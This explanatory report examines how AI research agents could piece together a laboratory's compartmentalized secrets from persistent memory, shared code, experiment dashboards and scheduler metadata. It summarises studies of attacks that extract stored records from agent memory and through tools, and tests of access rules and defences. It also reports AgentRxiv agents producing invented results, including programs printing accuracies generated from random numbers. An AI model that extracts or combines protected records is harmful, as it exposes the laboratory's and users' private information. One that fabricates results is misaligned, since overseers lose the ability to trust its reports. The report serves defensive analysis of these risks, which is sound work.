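# How AI research agents could piece together a laboratory's secrets from memory, shared tools and metadata

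## How separate records can add up to a secret

Research agents are AI systems that carry out research tasks with tools such as a code editor, a search function and a computing cluster. The large AI laboratories now give them a good part of the daily work of building new models, including writing code, starting and monitoring experiments, and finding out why experiments failed. Laboratories also have reason to keep some projects separate, so that few people know enough to reveal a whole method. An agent that works on several projects can weaken that separation without breaking into anything, because records that look harmless and reveal little individually may together reveal something the laboratory meant to keep secret. Combining records in this way is called aggregation.

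### What a laboratory protects

A laboratory can lock away a finished model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, more easily than the knowledge of how to make it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines an algorithmic insight as a technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves AI systems. Examples include a new way to clean training data, a change to the network's architecture and a trick that makes the finished model cheaper to run. Weights and raw datasets do not count. Some insights fill tens of thousands of lines of code and others fit into a few sentences, but the short ones can be just as valuable.

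METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates how closely laboratories guard such knowledge. Anthropic, the laboratory behind the Claude models, gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, unusual access but could redact non-public information. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that some of the redactions are hard even to describe without revealing their contents.

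Organisations usually protect a secret by dividing it among compartments, which are sets of information, people and systems kept apart from the rest of the organisation. The need-to-know rule gives access only to those whose current task requires it. When a laboratory is preparing a new model, for example, the data group may know how the text is filtered, the architecture group may know the network design, and the operators of the computing cluster may know only that a big job is coming. A careless remark or a stolen laptop then exposes only one part of the method.

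An organisation can leave many minor records open to all its staff at little risk because people have limits that nobody writes into a policy. A person belongs to one or two teams, reads slowly, forgets job numbers and has little reason to scroll through another group's dashboard. An agent can read several thousand log lines during one task, and its next task may be for a different project.

### How much of the research agents now do

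OpenAI reports a rapid rise in the share of research tasks that agents complete on their own. Its November 2026 update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, put the share at 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

The agents' running time has grown too. OpenAI's earlier September report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), counted 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday in the research organisation in mid-August. Before June, the agents' total was still lower than the humans'. An article about the November update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives a later figure of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day. It adds that by mid-October more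 than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once.

Anthropic published comparable numbers in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic rated 26% of its AI research and development as work that Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. The company reached that rating by going through Slack messages and other internal work records, an uncontroversial form of aggregation that turned scattered, unremarkable traces of daily work into a figure about the whole laboratory.

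All of this is self-reported, and running time doesn't measure useful work. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The figures also don't show how many projects a single agent serves, which is what matters for compartments. The September report hints that agents may work across many projects. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Staff described agents as excellent at troubleshooting the internal research infrastructure. Helpdesk staff see everyone's problems, and if agents take over that role, they will too, unless the laboratory runs a separate helpdesk for each compartment.

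### Four channels

A channel is any record or service through which a piece of information from one project can reach an agent working on another. Four kinds of channel are standard in AI research, and each exists for a good reason.

Persistent memory is a collection of notes, summaries or past records that software stores outside the model and feeds back to it in later tasks. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so without this memory it retains nothing from earlier tasks. An agent that spent an afternoon working out which network setting stalls a job would have to work it out again the next day. The same memory can bring a note from one project into a task for another.

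Shared code is the library of training software that many projects import. It also contains comments, default values, benchmark results and a history of who changed what and when. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic says more than 80% of the code going into its production codebase comes from Claude. An agent that edits a shared library has to read at least part of it, including other groups' recent changes.

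An experiment tracker is software that records each training run's settings, code version, curves and results on a shared dashboard. Agents already monitor training runs well, with a 79% success rate in OpenAI's November breakdown. To judge whether a curve looks healthy, an agent needs to compare it with other curves, which may belong to someone else.

The scheduler is the software that queues jobs on a computing cluster and records each job's name, author and size, and where, when and for how long it ran. These records are metadata, or data about the work rather than its content. Clusters also collect telemetry, which is automatic measurements of processor load, memory use and power draw. An agent launching a run has to find free machines, and a shared queue can show it everyone's jobs. OpenAI's agents launched training runs successfully in 35% of cases, so more information may reach agents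 this way as they improve.

### Reach and retention

Two properties of an agent and its surroundings determine whether the agent can combine fragments from these channels. Reach is what the agent can read during one task. Retention is what the agent, or a later copy of it, can still use after the task ends.

An agent with wide access and no memory can still combine fragments, but only if they all turn up in the same task. If it is asked why a job runs slowly, it may open the queue, the library and three dashboards within ten minutes, and everything it reads is together in its context, the text that a model can take into account at once. When the task closes, the fragments are gone, except for whatever the agent wrote into its answer, its code or its bug report. That exception is easy to overlook, but a bug report that mentions another project's settings will still exist years after the session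 ends.

An agent that has a memory but can open only one project's records at a time collects information more slowly. It might work for the data group one week and the architecture group the next, with permission each time. Need-to-know rules limit which records it can open for its current task, but it keeps its notes from earlier ones. An access log would show nothing odd, because each read was legitimate when it happened.

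An agent with both wide access and memory can combine fragments from different systems and different months. The number of possible pairs also grows quickly, from 45 with ten notes to 4,950 with a hundred. Nearly all of those pairs are useless, but an agent that searches its notes by topic can find the one that matters without checking every pair.

Aggregation can also happen when no single agent has wide reach or its own memory, if many agents write to a common store. Anyone who reads the store in effect has the combined reach of all the writers for as long as the entries remain. Laboratories build such stores deliberately. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, in which nine parallel agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings through a common forum. Over 800 cumulative hours,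 they recovered 97% of the performance gap on an AI safety problem, while two human researchers had recovered 23% in a week. The comparison doesn't show how much the forum contributed, since the agents also worked far more hours. Because all nine agents worked on one problem, their forum did not carry information between compartments. If they had come from nine separate projects, each reader would have had access to findings from eight other projects.

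### An example with numbers

The following figures are invented but realistic for a large language model. GPUs are the processors that train the model, and tokens are the word fragments that software splits the training text into.

| Record | Fragment | What it reveals alone |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | One job held 4,096 GPUs for 30 days | Someone trained something large |
| Hardware notes | Each GPU peaks at 10¹⁵ operations per second | A catalogue figure |
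| Benchmark in the shared code | Training reaches about 40% of that peak | The library is reasonably efficient |
| Experiment tracker | The run used 10 trillion tokens | The amount of text |

Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds. The total computation C is the number of GPUs, multiplied by the time, the peak speed and the share of the peak that the run actually reached:

C ≈ 4,096 × 2,592,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 ≈ 4.25 × 10²⁴ operations

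A rule of thumb connects this total with the size of the model. For a dense transformer, a transformer network in which every parameter works on every token, C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and D the number of tokens. The six comes from counting. Each parameter costs roughly one multiplication and one addition per token when the model makes its prediction, and about twice as much again when the training procedure works out how to adjust it. Solving for N:

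N ≈ C / 6D ≈ (4.25 × 10²⁴) / (6 × 10¹³) ≈ 71 billion parameters

The 40% figure is the least certain input, since the benchmark may come from a different run. At 30% the estimate falls to 53 billion parameters and at 50% it rises to 88 billion, a range still narrow enough to distinguish this model from one with 10 billion or 500 billion. The token count matters more. Without it, the other three fragments give only the product of N and D, and a model of 35 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would fit them as well as one of 142 billion trained on 5 trillion. A laboratory could have prevented this particular calculation by hiding only the token count.

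The estimate depends on three assumptions. The first is that the model is dense. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some of the parameters work on each token, so the formula gives only the number of active parameters, and the full model may be several times larger. The second is that no time was lost. If crashes and restarts took up a tenth of the thirty days, the true figure is 64 billion. The third is that the job was a single run. Two equal runs side by side, each with its own 10 trillion tokens, would mean two models of 35 billion parameters. An agent with more records can check each assumption. For example, a setting called `num_experts` on the dashboard would suggest that the model is not dense, and telemetry would show the idle hours.

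A competitor would want the two numbers because they show how the laboratory chose to spend its computing budget, at about 140 tokens for each parameter. But the four records contain nothing about how the data group filtered the text, what the training procedure optimised or whether the model performed well. A rival who copied the size and the token count using standard techniques would get an ordinary model.

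One more fragment could change that. Suppose someone merged a change into the shared library two days before the job began, adding a term to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes. The date suggests a link between the change and the run, and the code shows the technique. Or suppose the tracker lists a setting called `synthetic_fraction` with the value 0.35. The name suggests that the laboratory mixes machine-written text into its data, and the number suggests how much. Small jobs can reveal more than the big one. If twelve short runs in the preceding weeks each used a different value of that setting, and the long run used one of the twelve, then that value probably worked best, and anyone who reads the records learns the result of the search without running it.

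So far in the example, the agent has seen all the records at once, but with memory it can gather them at different times. In early March an agent helps one group find free machines and saves a note that the job heron-3 holds 4,096 GPUs until the end of the month, which it will need for the next request for machines. Three weeks later it runs a benchmark for the people who maintain the library, and stores the 40% along with the hardware's peak speed. In May a different group asks it for a healthy loss curve to compare with its own, and the dashboard shows a run named heron-3, with 10 trillion tokens. The agent searches its memory for that name and finds the March note, then searches for the hardware and finds the benchmark, so all four figures are now in one context. The note is still in memory even though the job left the queue weeks ago and the agent may since have lost its access to the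 scheduler.

The agent can connect these records because they share the name heron-3. Records from different systems can be combined only if something shows that they concern the same run, such as a job name, an author, a code version or a starting time. If the tracker had used another label, the agent would have had to match the records by date and size, which is not hard on a cluster that ran only one 4,096-GPU job that month. Nobody in this example asked for a secret, and the agent had an ordinary reason to read each record. But if the group next asks how large heron-3 was, the agent can answer.

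## What research agents gain from shared records: the AgentRxiv experiment

Every record in the heron-3 example existed because somebody needed it, so a laboratory loses something when it closes a channel. In *AgentRxiv*, Schmidgall and Moor (2025) measured part of that loss. They built a server where groups of AI agents post research reports and read one another's, and also ran the research without access to the earlier reports.

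### How an agent group works and what it posts

Each group was a copy of Agent Laboratory, an existing system in which several language-model agents take the roles of a research team. The system usually starts with a research idea from a person, but in this experiment it received only a direction: "Improve accuracy on MATH-500 using reasoning and prompt engineering." MATH-500 is a test of 500 mathematics problems. The agents ran on OpenAI's o3-mini and tried to improve the performance of another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini. They changed how they prompted the model and combined its answers, but not its weights.

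A group went through the same steps for every report:

1. An agent in the role of a PhD student searched the literature and read five public papers from arXiv, a server for scientific preprints, and five reports from AgentRxiv.
2. The PhD and postdoc agents planned an experiment.
3. Two engineer agents prepared the data, and a module called mle-solver wrote the code, ran it, repaired errors and revised it according to scores from a language model.
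4. The professor and PhD agents wrote up the results and uploaded the report.

The server extracted each report's text and made it available to all groups at once. When an agent typed a search query, the server turned it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It did the same for every stored report and ranked the reports by how close their vectors were in direction to the query's. An agent could therefore find a report it didn't know existed.

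### Accuracy with and without earlier reports

A single group of agents produced 40 reports, and its best method raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 70.2% to 78.2%. That method, Simultaneous Divergence Averaging, makes the model reason along several paths and uses the confidence of each path to choose an answer. The agents also extended earlier work without being told to. For instance, after a report on Progressive Confidence Cascade, they produced an improved version named PCC+.

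Schmidgall and Moor then repeated the procedure without AgentRxiv, which left the group with only the public papers. Its best accuracy barely rose after about ten reports and stayed just below 74%. In a third set-up, three groups worked in parallel and each could read what the others had posted.

| Set-up | What the agents could read | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | – | 70.2% |
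| One group | Public papers | 73.4–73.8% |
| One group | Public papers and its own earlier reports | 78.2% |
| Three groups in parallel | Public papers and all three groups' reports | 79.8% |

The single group wrote 40 reports in 50.6 hours, at a cost of $92. The three parallel groups wrote 120 reports for about $280, and the slowest group took 64 hours. Both work out to about $2.30 per report, although the paper also gives an average of $3.11. The parallel groups reached 76.2% after seven reports, while the single group needed 23. The seven probably refers to each group's own reports, which would mean the three groups had written about 21 in total by then. If so, working in parallel saved time but hardly reduced the total number of reports needed.

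### Whose reports made the difference

The group with access to earlier reports scored 78.2%, and the group without access scored 73.8%. The second group had lost access even to its own reports, which a compartmentalized team would keep. The 4.4-point difference therefore measures the effect of a project losing its own earlier work.

The effect of separating groups is better estimated by comparing a group that reads only its own reports with one that also reads other groups' reports. Three further runs of a single group averaged 77.4%, and the three parallel groups averaged 78.7%, a difference of 1.3 points, or six or seven problems out of 500. Compared with the original single run, the difference is only half a point. The 79.8% is the best result of three groups, so some of its lead comes from having more attempts. With so few runs, the apparent benefit of reading other groups' reports could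 be chance.

The larger gap is more convincing but also has weaknesses. On 500 problems, an accuracy near 76% has a standard error of about 1.9 points from chance alone. The paper also reports the best of many methods on the same problems it used to compare them, which inflates the winner's score. Both conditions had that advantage, however, so it doesn't explain why one of them stalled. The winning method also worked on other benchmarks, raising GPT-4o mini from 74.9% to 81.6% on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and from 63.1% to 70.8% on MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average over five models fell slightly, from 52.2% to 51.6%.

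Some reports contained invented results. When code failed, the repair step sometimes deleted the core of the method to remove the error, and some programs printed plausible accuracies generated from random numbers. Schmidgall and Moor suspect that the system's scoring of drafts made this worse, because it probably favoured reports with high accuracies. They checked the code and output by hand before publishing any accuracy, but other groups could read a report as soon as it was uploaded, so a false result could have spread before the check.

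All the groups had the same goal and worked on ways of prompting one model. Two compartments in an AI laboratory might instead work on different problems, such as data filtering and network design. Most of one team's reports would then be useless to the other, but a few might save it months of work. The experiment can't show how often that would happen, and nobody knows whether its result would hold for methods that change how a model is trained.

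### Memory carried from one task to the next

Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, tested how much memory helps agents when the task changes. They gave five agents, running on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot AI, series of three to five related machine-learning tasks, with 30 minutes for each task. The tasks included forecasting electricity use and finding the formula behind noisy data. In one condition, the agent kept its conversation, files and results from task to task. In the other, it started each task with a new session and an empty workspace.

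All five agents worked faster with memory. Speed here means an agent's best score so far on a 100-point scale, averaged over the 30 minutes, with zero for the time before its first valid solution. Gains ranged from 3.0 to 21.3 points, and much of the improvement came from reaching a first solution sooner. Kimi K3, which gained the most, reached one in 9.5 minutes instead of 18.7. Holding a score of about 73 for those extra 9.2 minutes adds roughly 22 points to the 30-minute average, which accounts for its entire gain.

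The agents without memory then caught up, going from an average of 24.0 points behind after a quarter of the time to 1.2 points behind at the deadline. Memory clearly improved the final solution only for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored lowest without memory and gained 7.6 points with it. The other four agents' scores changed by less than one point in either direction. Most of these figures come from a single pair of runs, though repeats with one agent gave similar results.

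On this evidence, an agent without memory mainly loses time. How much that matters depends on the size of the experiment it has to repeat. Losing half an hour on a small dataset matters little, but the loss could be serious if the agent has to launch another large training run to rediscover a setting.

### General lessons and project findings

An agent can carry both general lessons and project findings from one project to another. General lessons, such as how to debug a stalled job or why to save a valid result before tuning it, help on almost any project. Project findings are results that another team would otherwise need its own experiments to obtain, such as the best value of `synthetic_fraction` in the earlier example. Only sharing findings conflicts with holding projects in separate compartments. If most of the benefit of memory comes from general lessons, a laboratory can get most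 of that benefit and still keep its projects separate.

Evidence from coding tasks suggests that it does. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent notes from benchmarks other than the one it was working on. Its average success rate over six benchmarks rose from 52.3% to 56.0%. A language model examined the tasks the agent had failed without notes and solved with them. It attributed only 5.5% of the gains to a transferred algorithm or problem-solving strategy, and the rest to procedural guidance, such as inspecting the files first, respecting the required output format and testing each change. In a separate comparison on three benchmarks, notes that gave little hint of their original task helped slightly more than notes that revealed it (53.4% against 52.3%).

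But these notes came from unrelated benchmarks, so they held few findings the agent could have used. A fairer test would compare relevant findings with irrelevant ones, and Qin and colleagues came closest to this in a smaller experiment on energy forecasting. Each task began in a new session, and the only material passed on from earlier tasks was short cards in which agents had recorded claims, evidence and recommended actions. Some agents got cards from the same series of tasks, some from an unrelated series and some none. The table gives the change in the final score, in points out of 100.

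| Agent | Relevant cards compared with no cards | Relevant cards compared with unrelated cards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | +0.3 | −3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +14.7 | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | +5.0 | +0.2 |

Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 clearly benefited from cards, but unrelated cards helped them just as much. The unrelated cards probably worked as general lessons, since at least some came from other forecasting tasks that used health and currency data.

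Relevant cards did change how the agents began. On a solar-power task, they pointed an agent to a repeating daily pattern, and its first solution had an error of 0.54, compared with 1.41 for an agent with unrelated cards. By the end, the errors were 0.41 and 0.48. In another case the relevant cards did harm. They described a nearly identical dataset and the best method found so far, and Sonnet 4.6 stayed with that method. It had a working model after 9 minutes instead of 21, but its final error was larger than with unrelated cards or none. The experiment covers only four tasks per agent, too few to rule out a benefit from relevant findings.

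A laboratory also has to decide what form the shared material should take. In *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), seven models each wrote a short file of lessons after one research task and then attempted others in the same category. Their average change in score ranged from a loss of 0.017 to a gain of 0.093 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained the most. Its lessons were about checking constraints, verifying results and undoing bad changes, and its zero-score runs fell from 13 out of 57 to none. Specific tricks often transferred badly. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, spent six rounds adding a cache, which stores answers for reuse, to a task where the inputs hardly ever repeated.

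Li and colleagues also gave three of the models access to the whole workspace from the earlier task, and all three did worse with it than with the short file. In this test, sharing the raw records had no benefit to justify the exposure. The short file can still expose findings, because it lists what worked and what failed, and a single line can be enough to reveal a finding.

None of these experiments sorts notes by whether a compartment's rules would allow them to leave. HASTE, a system described in *Why Solve It Twice?* (Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane, 2026), comes closest. It sorts an agent's notes into global ones, ones for a domain such as text or images, and ones for a single competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning contests. HASTE first tried 22 past competitions without notes and won medals in 9. It then retried the other 13 with only the global and domain notes and won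 medals in 8. A second attempt without notes might also have won some of those medals, and the researchers ran the series only once. A separate test on eight competitions suggests that restricting what an agent reads can improve its work. The agent won medals in all eight when it loaded only the notes that matched its task, but in five when it loaded all 159 notes and in five when it had none.

But HASTE sorts notes by how widely they apply, while a laboratory would have to sort them by how much they give away. One of HASTE's domain notes lists DeBERTa-v3-base as the strongest starting model for classifying text within a 12-hour budget. The agent learned this in one competition and used it in two others. The note is a project finding by the definition above, even though it reads like general advice. The same is true of many algorithmic insights, because a technique that improves only one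 model is worth little to a competitor. After each round, a language model in HASTE moves notes that seem useful elsewhere into a wider tier. In a laboratory with compartments, the same rule could send the most valuable findings to every project.

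## Getting stored records back out of an agent's memory

Whether one team's finding reaches another team's agent depends on how the memory software saves notes and selects which ones to retrieve. Both steps happen in ordinary software that a laboratory can inspect and change.

### How a record travels from one task to the next

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Isolated but Exposed*, describe the usual design as a loop in which the agent retrieves, plans, acts and writes. The March note about heron-3 would pass through it like this:

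1. The agent finishes its search for free machines, and the memory software saves a record of the task, either word for word or after a language model has shortened it.
2. The software indexes the record, usually by turning its text into a vector, as the AgentRxiv server did with reports.
3. Weeks later a new request arrives. The software compares it with the records in the index and picks the *k* closest, where *k* is a small number such as three or five.
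4. The software pastes those records into the model's prompt, along with its standing instructions and the new request. The model can now use them in its answer, its code or its next search.

Many agents repeat the last two steps several times within a task, because the software also uses each tool result as a search query. In the earlier example, the agent chose to search its memory for heron-3, but with automatic retrieval the dashboard's reply could have brought up the March note without the agent deciding to search.

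The contents of an agent's memory after a few months depend on the kind of store. A log of past cases keeps each request together with what the agent did about it, so every entry comes from a single task. A set of summaries is shorter because a language model extracts the main facts from each session. The model may also merge them with older facts, so one entry can draw on several projects. A folder of notes consists of text files that the agent opens and rewrites itself. The folder may have no index, in which case the agent looks through the file names and opens whatever seems useful.

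### Where a project boundary can hold

The best place for a boundary is between matching and insertion, before the model has read anything. Liu (2026), in *Authorization Before Context*, works out a rule for a personal assistant that talks with different groups of people. Each record F carries a list of the people who were present when the assistant saved it, called its audience. The software admits the record to a conversation C only if

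V(C) ⊆ Aud(F)

which means that everyone now present, V(C), must already belong to the record's audience. If the software can't tell who is present, it admits only public records.

Suppose a laboratory adopted this rule, with Ana and Ben working on data and Ben and Chloe on architecture. A note from a data task has the audience {Ana, Ben}, so a task for Ben and Chloe can't use it. A task for Ben alone can use notes from both projects. He was allowed to know everything in them, but he probably wouldn't remember nearly as much. The laboratory would also have to count everyone who can read the agent's output as present, which may mean the whole company if the agent commits code to a shared library.

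Liu tested the rule on 79 invented scenarios, and no forbidden record entered a prompt. The check doesn't depend on how a model behaves, so this result was guaranteed if the code worked correctly. But the check needs correct labels, and merging records destroys those labels. One store in Liu's system contained summaries that combined facts from several audiences without recording which audience each fact came from. The software could not check these summaries fact by fact, so it withheld them from everyone except the owner.

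A log is the easiest store to divide by project. Summaries can be divided too, as long as the software never merges them across projects. A notes folder needs a separate directory for each project, because a single file of cluster tips could soon contain lines from five projects. Giving each agent its own memory doesn't separate the projects if the same agent works for several of them.

### The 2025 extraction experiment

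Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory*, measured how much a stranger could get out of a memory with no such boundary. They used two existing agents, both running on GPT-4o. EHRAgent answers clinicians' questions by writing code that searches hospital records. The other, built on the RAP framework, shops in a simulated online store. Each agent's memory held 200 past cases. The stranger knew roughly what the agent was for and could type requests and see the results, but had no direct access to the model, its prompt or the memory.

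Another model, GPT-4, wrote 30 requests for each agent. Each request asked for the earlier cases in the agent's prompt and told the agent to return them in a form it could normally output. The requests recovered 50 distinct past questions from the hospital agent and 26 from the shopping agent, or 25% and 13% of the two memories. Without the instruction about form, the totals fell to 36 and 6. The drop was larger for the shopping agent because it can only search and click, so it couldn't reply to a plain request for text. The figure of 30 slightly understates the number of attempts, since Wang and colleagues tried a request up to three times if it didn't return everything.

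In 83% of the hospital requests and 87% of the shopping requests, the agent returned every past question that the search had put into its prompt. The search was the main limit on how many records could be extracted. Thirty requests with four records each could have retrieved 120 different records from the hospital log, but they retrieved only 55 because many requests brought up the same ones.

The content of the records seems to have mattered little. Wang and colleagues also built a question-answering agent whose memory held 200 exam questions instead of private data, and 30 general requests recovered 27 or 28 of them, depending on the search method. In every case they counted only the past questions and not the agent's solutions, because they reasoned that an attacker could easily reproduce the solutions. An attacker couldn't easily reproduce a research result that took a month of training.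 The solutions were also in the prompt, and nothing in the design would have stopped the agent from revealing them.

### What raised and lowered the leakage

The table gives the number of distinct records that 30 requests recovered when Wang and colleagues changed one part of the design.

| Design choice | Change | Hospital agent | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity measure | Spelling → meaning | 50 → 20 | 46 → 26 |
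| Records retrieved per request | 1 → 5 | 8 → 59 | 11 → 32 |
| Memory size | 50 → 500 records | 31 → 59 | 18 → 34 |
| Underlying model | GPT-4o → Llama 3 70B | – | 26 → 17 |

The measure based on spelling was edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. By that measure, heron-3 and heron-8 are almost identical, while "speed" and "throughput" are far apart. The 30 requests differed in wording and length but meant nearly the same thing, so a search by spelling matched them with different records, while a search by meaning kept returning the same few.

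That protection weakened when the questioner knew the measure and named a different topic in each request. When the agents searched by meaning, 50 such requests extracted 58 records instead of 24 from the hospital agent, and 49 instead of 32 from the shopping agent. A research agent constantly names new topics in its normal work, so searching by meaning would protect a laboratory's memory even less.

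Retrieving more records per request increases leakage because a request can expose only the records that reach the prompt. A larger memory makes different requests more likely to retrieve different records. But the share of records that leaked fell as the memory grew, from 62% to 12% on the hospital agent and from 36% to 7% on the shopping agent.

Llama's lower figure is no reason to choose a weaker model. Llama completed only 8% of its ordinary shopping tasks, compared with about 40% for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it followed the questioner's requests about as poorly.

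### Newer models and separated memories

Wang and colleagues point out that their agents kept every user's cases in one memory. Gao and colleagues say that OpenAI, Anthropic and the memory-software company Mem0 now tie each user's memory to a separate identifier. A request from one user then can't retrieve another's records, however it is worded.

Gao and colleagues found that stored records can also leak through the tools an agent uses. When an agent calls an outside service, it may include remembered details in what it sends. A malicious service used this to recover 80.0% of the records from agents running on GPT-5-mini when it could act without limit, and 47.0% when users had triggered it only 20 times. A laboratory's tools are mostly its own, but if an agent searches a shared dashboard for a job name it remembers from another project, that name may end up in a log that others can read.

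*Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the 2025 type of attack with leaks through retrieved documents and tools. Extraction from memory was nearly complete, while retrieved documents leaked often but usually only in part. More weakly worded requests recovered far less.

Full separation doesn't suit a laboratory that wants to share some lessons between projects. *GateMem* (2026) tested a compromise, a shared memory with access rules, in which the model is told who is asking and what that person may see. Some test questions were designed to get around the rules. In office scenarios with about 18 people each, agents running on GPT-5.4 revealed protected information or failed to refuse in 16.4% to 33.9% of the access tests, depending on the memory system.

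Adding the requester's identity and the access rules to the retrieval step reduced the violation rate from 29.8% to 19.9% without making the office agents less useful. In medical scenarios it reduced violations from 25.0% to 10.9%, but the share of legitimate questions that the agents answered fully also fell, from 64.8% to 37.1%. A laboratory shouldn't rely on a model to enforce compartments if one in five of its answers to forbidden questions breaks the rules. *AIM* (2026) instead enforces access in the index, so that another user's private records never reach the model. Liu also enforces access before records enter the prompt.

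Shared memory is tempting because it improves agents' results. *PiSAs* (2026) tested agents that serve several users and found that adding private and shared memory made their results 14.2 to 24.9 percentage points more complete. But violations of the rules on who may see what also rose, from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%.

### When the agent combines the records itself

Nobody in the heron-3 example was trying to extract anything. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to that situation in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* They wrote 288 cases that each spread a personal secret over several sessions. One session might contain an appointment date, another a booking code, and a third the fact that the code stands for a counselling programme at a certain clinic. The agent then gets an ordinary task that doesn't require the secret, such as writing a packing list.

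The main tests used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, and instructed it not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three answers stated the whole secret. With the full history in its prompt, the model disclosed the secret in 22.9% of cases. When it instead used one of six memory systems, each returning at most five records, the rate was between 5.9% and 13.9%. The lowest rate was partly due to lost information, since all the necessary facts reached the model in only 60.2% of that system's trials.

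These rates don't translate directly to a laboratory. The models were small, and with the memory systems Qwen3.5-9B completed at most about a fifth of its tasks. The cases also involved private matters that a model has learned to treat with care, and the tasks gave it no reason to mention them. In a laboratory, answering a research question, such as how large heron-3 was, may require the combination of facts that should stay secret.

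Yang and colleagues also tested what links the records by replacing names and identifiers that appeared in several records with a different label in each place. In the 207 cases where all the sensitive facts remained visible, disclosure fell from 15.0% to 1.9% with MemGPT, which keeps memories in a hierarchy, and from 16.4% to 7.7% with A-Mem, which links notes to one another. A job name such as heron-3 links a laboratory's records in the same way. Dates and sizes can also link them, and relabelling would leave those unchanged.

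They compared this method with four other defences. The table gives the share of cases with a disclosure and, in brackets, the share of tasks completed.

| Defence | A-Mem | MemGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% (20%) | 11.1% (18%) |
| Stronger privacy instruction | 13.2% (20%) | 5.9% (21%) |
| Masking personal details | 0% (5%) | 0% (7%) |
| Different labels in each record | 5.6% (19%) | 1.4% (21%) |
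| Retrieving only one record | 0% (13%) | 0% (16%) |
| Filtering the answer | 0% (28%) | 0.3% (28%) |

Retrieving only a single record protected secrets perfectly because no record in the benchmark held a whole secret. In a laboratory, a single record can hold one, like HASTE's note about the best starting model for classifying text. Masking removed details that the tasks needed. Using different labels reduced task completion only slightly, but the agents refused more often and gave less helpful answers.

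Filtering looks like the best option in the table. A second model, which knew what the task permitted, removed forbidden details from each answer. The rise in completed tasks came mainly from tasks that also required the agent to leave out unrelated personal information. But a research agent could also use a secret without writing it in an answer. For example, after reading another project's record, it could set `synthetic_fraction` to 0.35 in a new training run. A filter that looks for secrets in text would have to recognise that this ordinary-looking number came from the other project.

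Shortening records before storage can also make them much harder to extract. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, planted random codes in 500 chat histories and tried to extract them. When the memory held key facts instead of the original text, the success rate fell from 73% to 29% on Gemma 3 12B and from 70% to 28% on GPT-4o-mini. The agents' ability to answer questions about the user dropped by only about five points. With the original text, retrieving six pieces instead of one raised extraction on Gemma from 47% to about 90%, but with key facts the number retrieved made no difference.

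Summaries tend to leave out details like random codes, however, whereas a good summary of an experiment should keep the best value of a training setting. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes memory in scientific agents as a ledger of hypotheses and evidence. The design in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) keeps task settings, generated code and version history in the shared workspace and leaves out conversations. That would protect a user's private chats, but a laboratory most needs to protect its settings and code.

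## Notes that outlast their project, and whether they can be deleted

Settings and code that an agent saves during a project stay in its memory after the project ends. The agent may then apply them to someone else's work without being asked. If the laboratory deletes the original record, a summary or script made from it may stay in use.

### How one user's instructions affected another's results

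In *No Attacker Needed*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents that serve several people from a single memory. Nobody in the experiment tried to steal or corrupt anything. One user gave an instruction that made sense for their own work, the agent stored the exchange, and another user later asked a related question without giving that instruction.

In one case, a user asked a hospital agent for the five most frequent lab tests and added that microbiology cultures should count as lab tests on the clinic's dashboard. The agent stored the code it wrote for this request. When the next user asked for the five most frequent lab tests, the agent reused the code and returned the wrong list.

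The researchers ran each later task with the memory as it was before the first user's request, and again with the new record added. They used only tasks that the agent solved correctly with the clean memory. The contamination rate is the share of runs in which the added record changed the result for the worse. It covers three types of contamination:

- Semantic contamination changes what the agent takes a term to mean. For example, it reads "last year" as the past 12 months when the later user means the calendar year.
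- Transformation contamination changes how the agent processes or presents a result. One user wanted hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero", and a later user who needed a number got "nonzero".
- Procedural contamination changes the agent's method. After a request to count each patient once, the agent did the same for a user who wanted every procedure counted.

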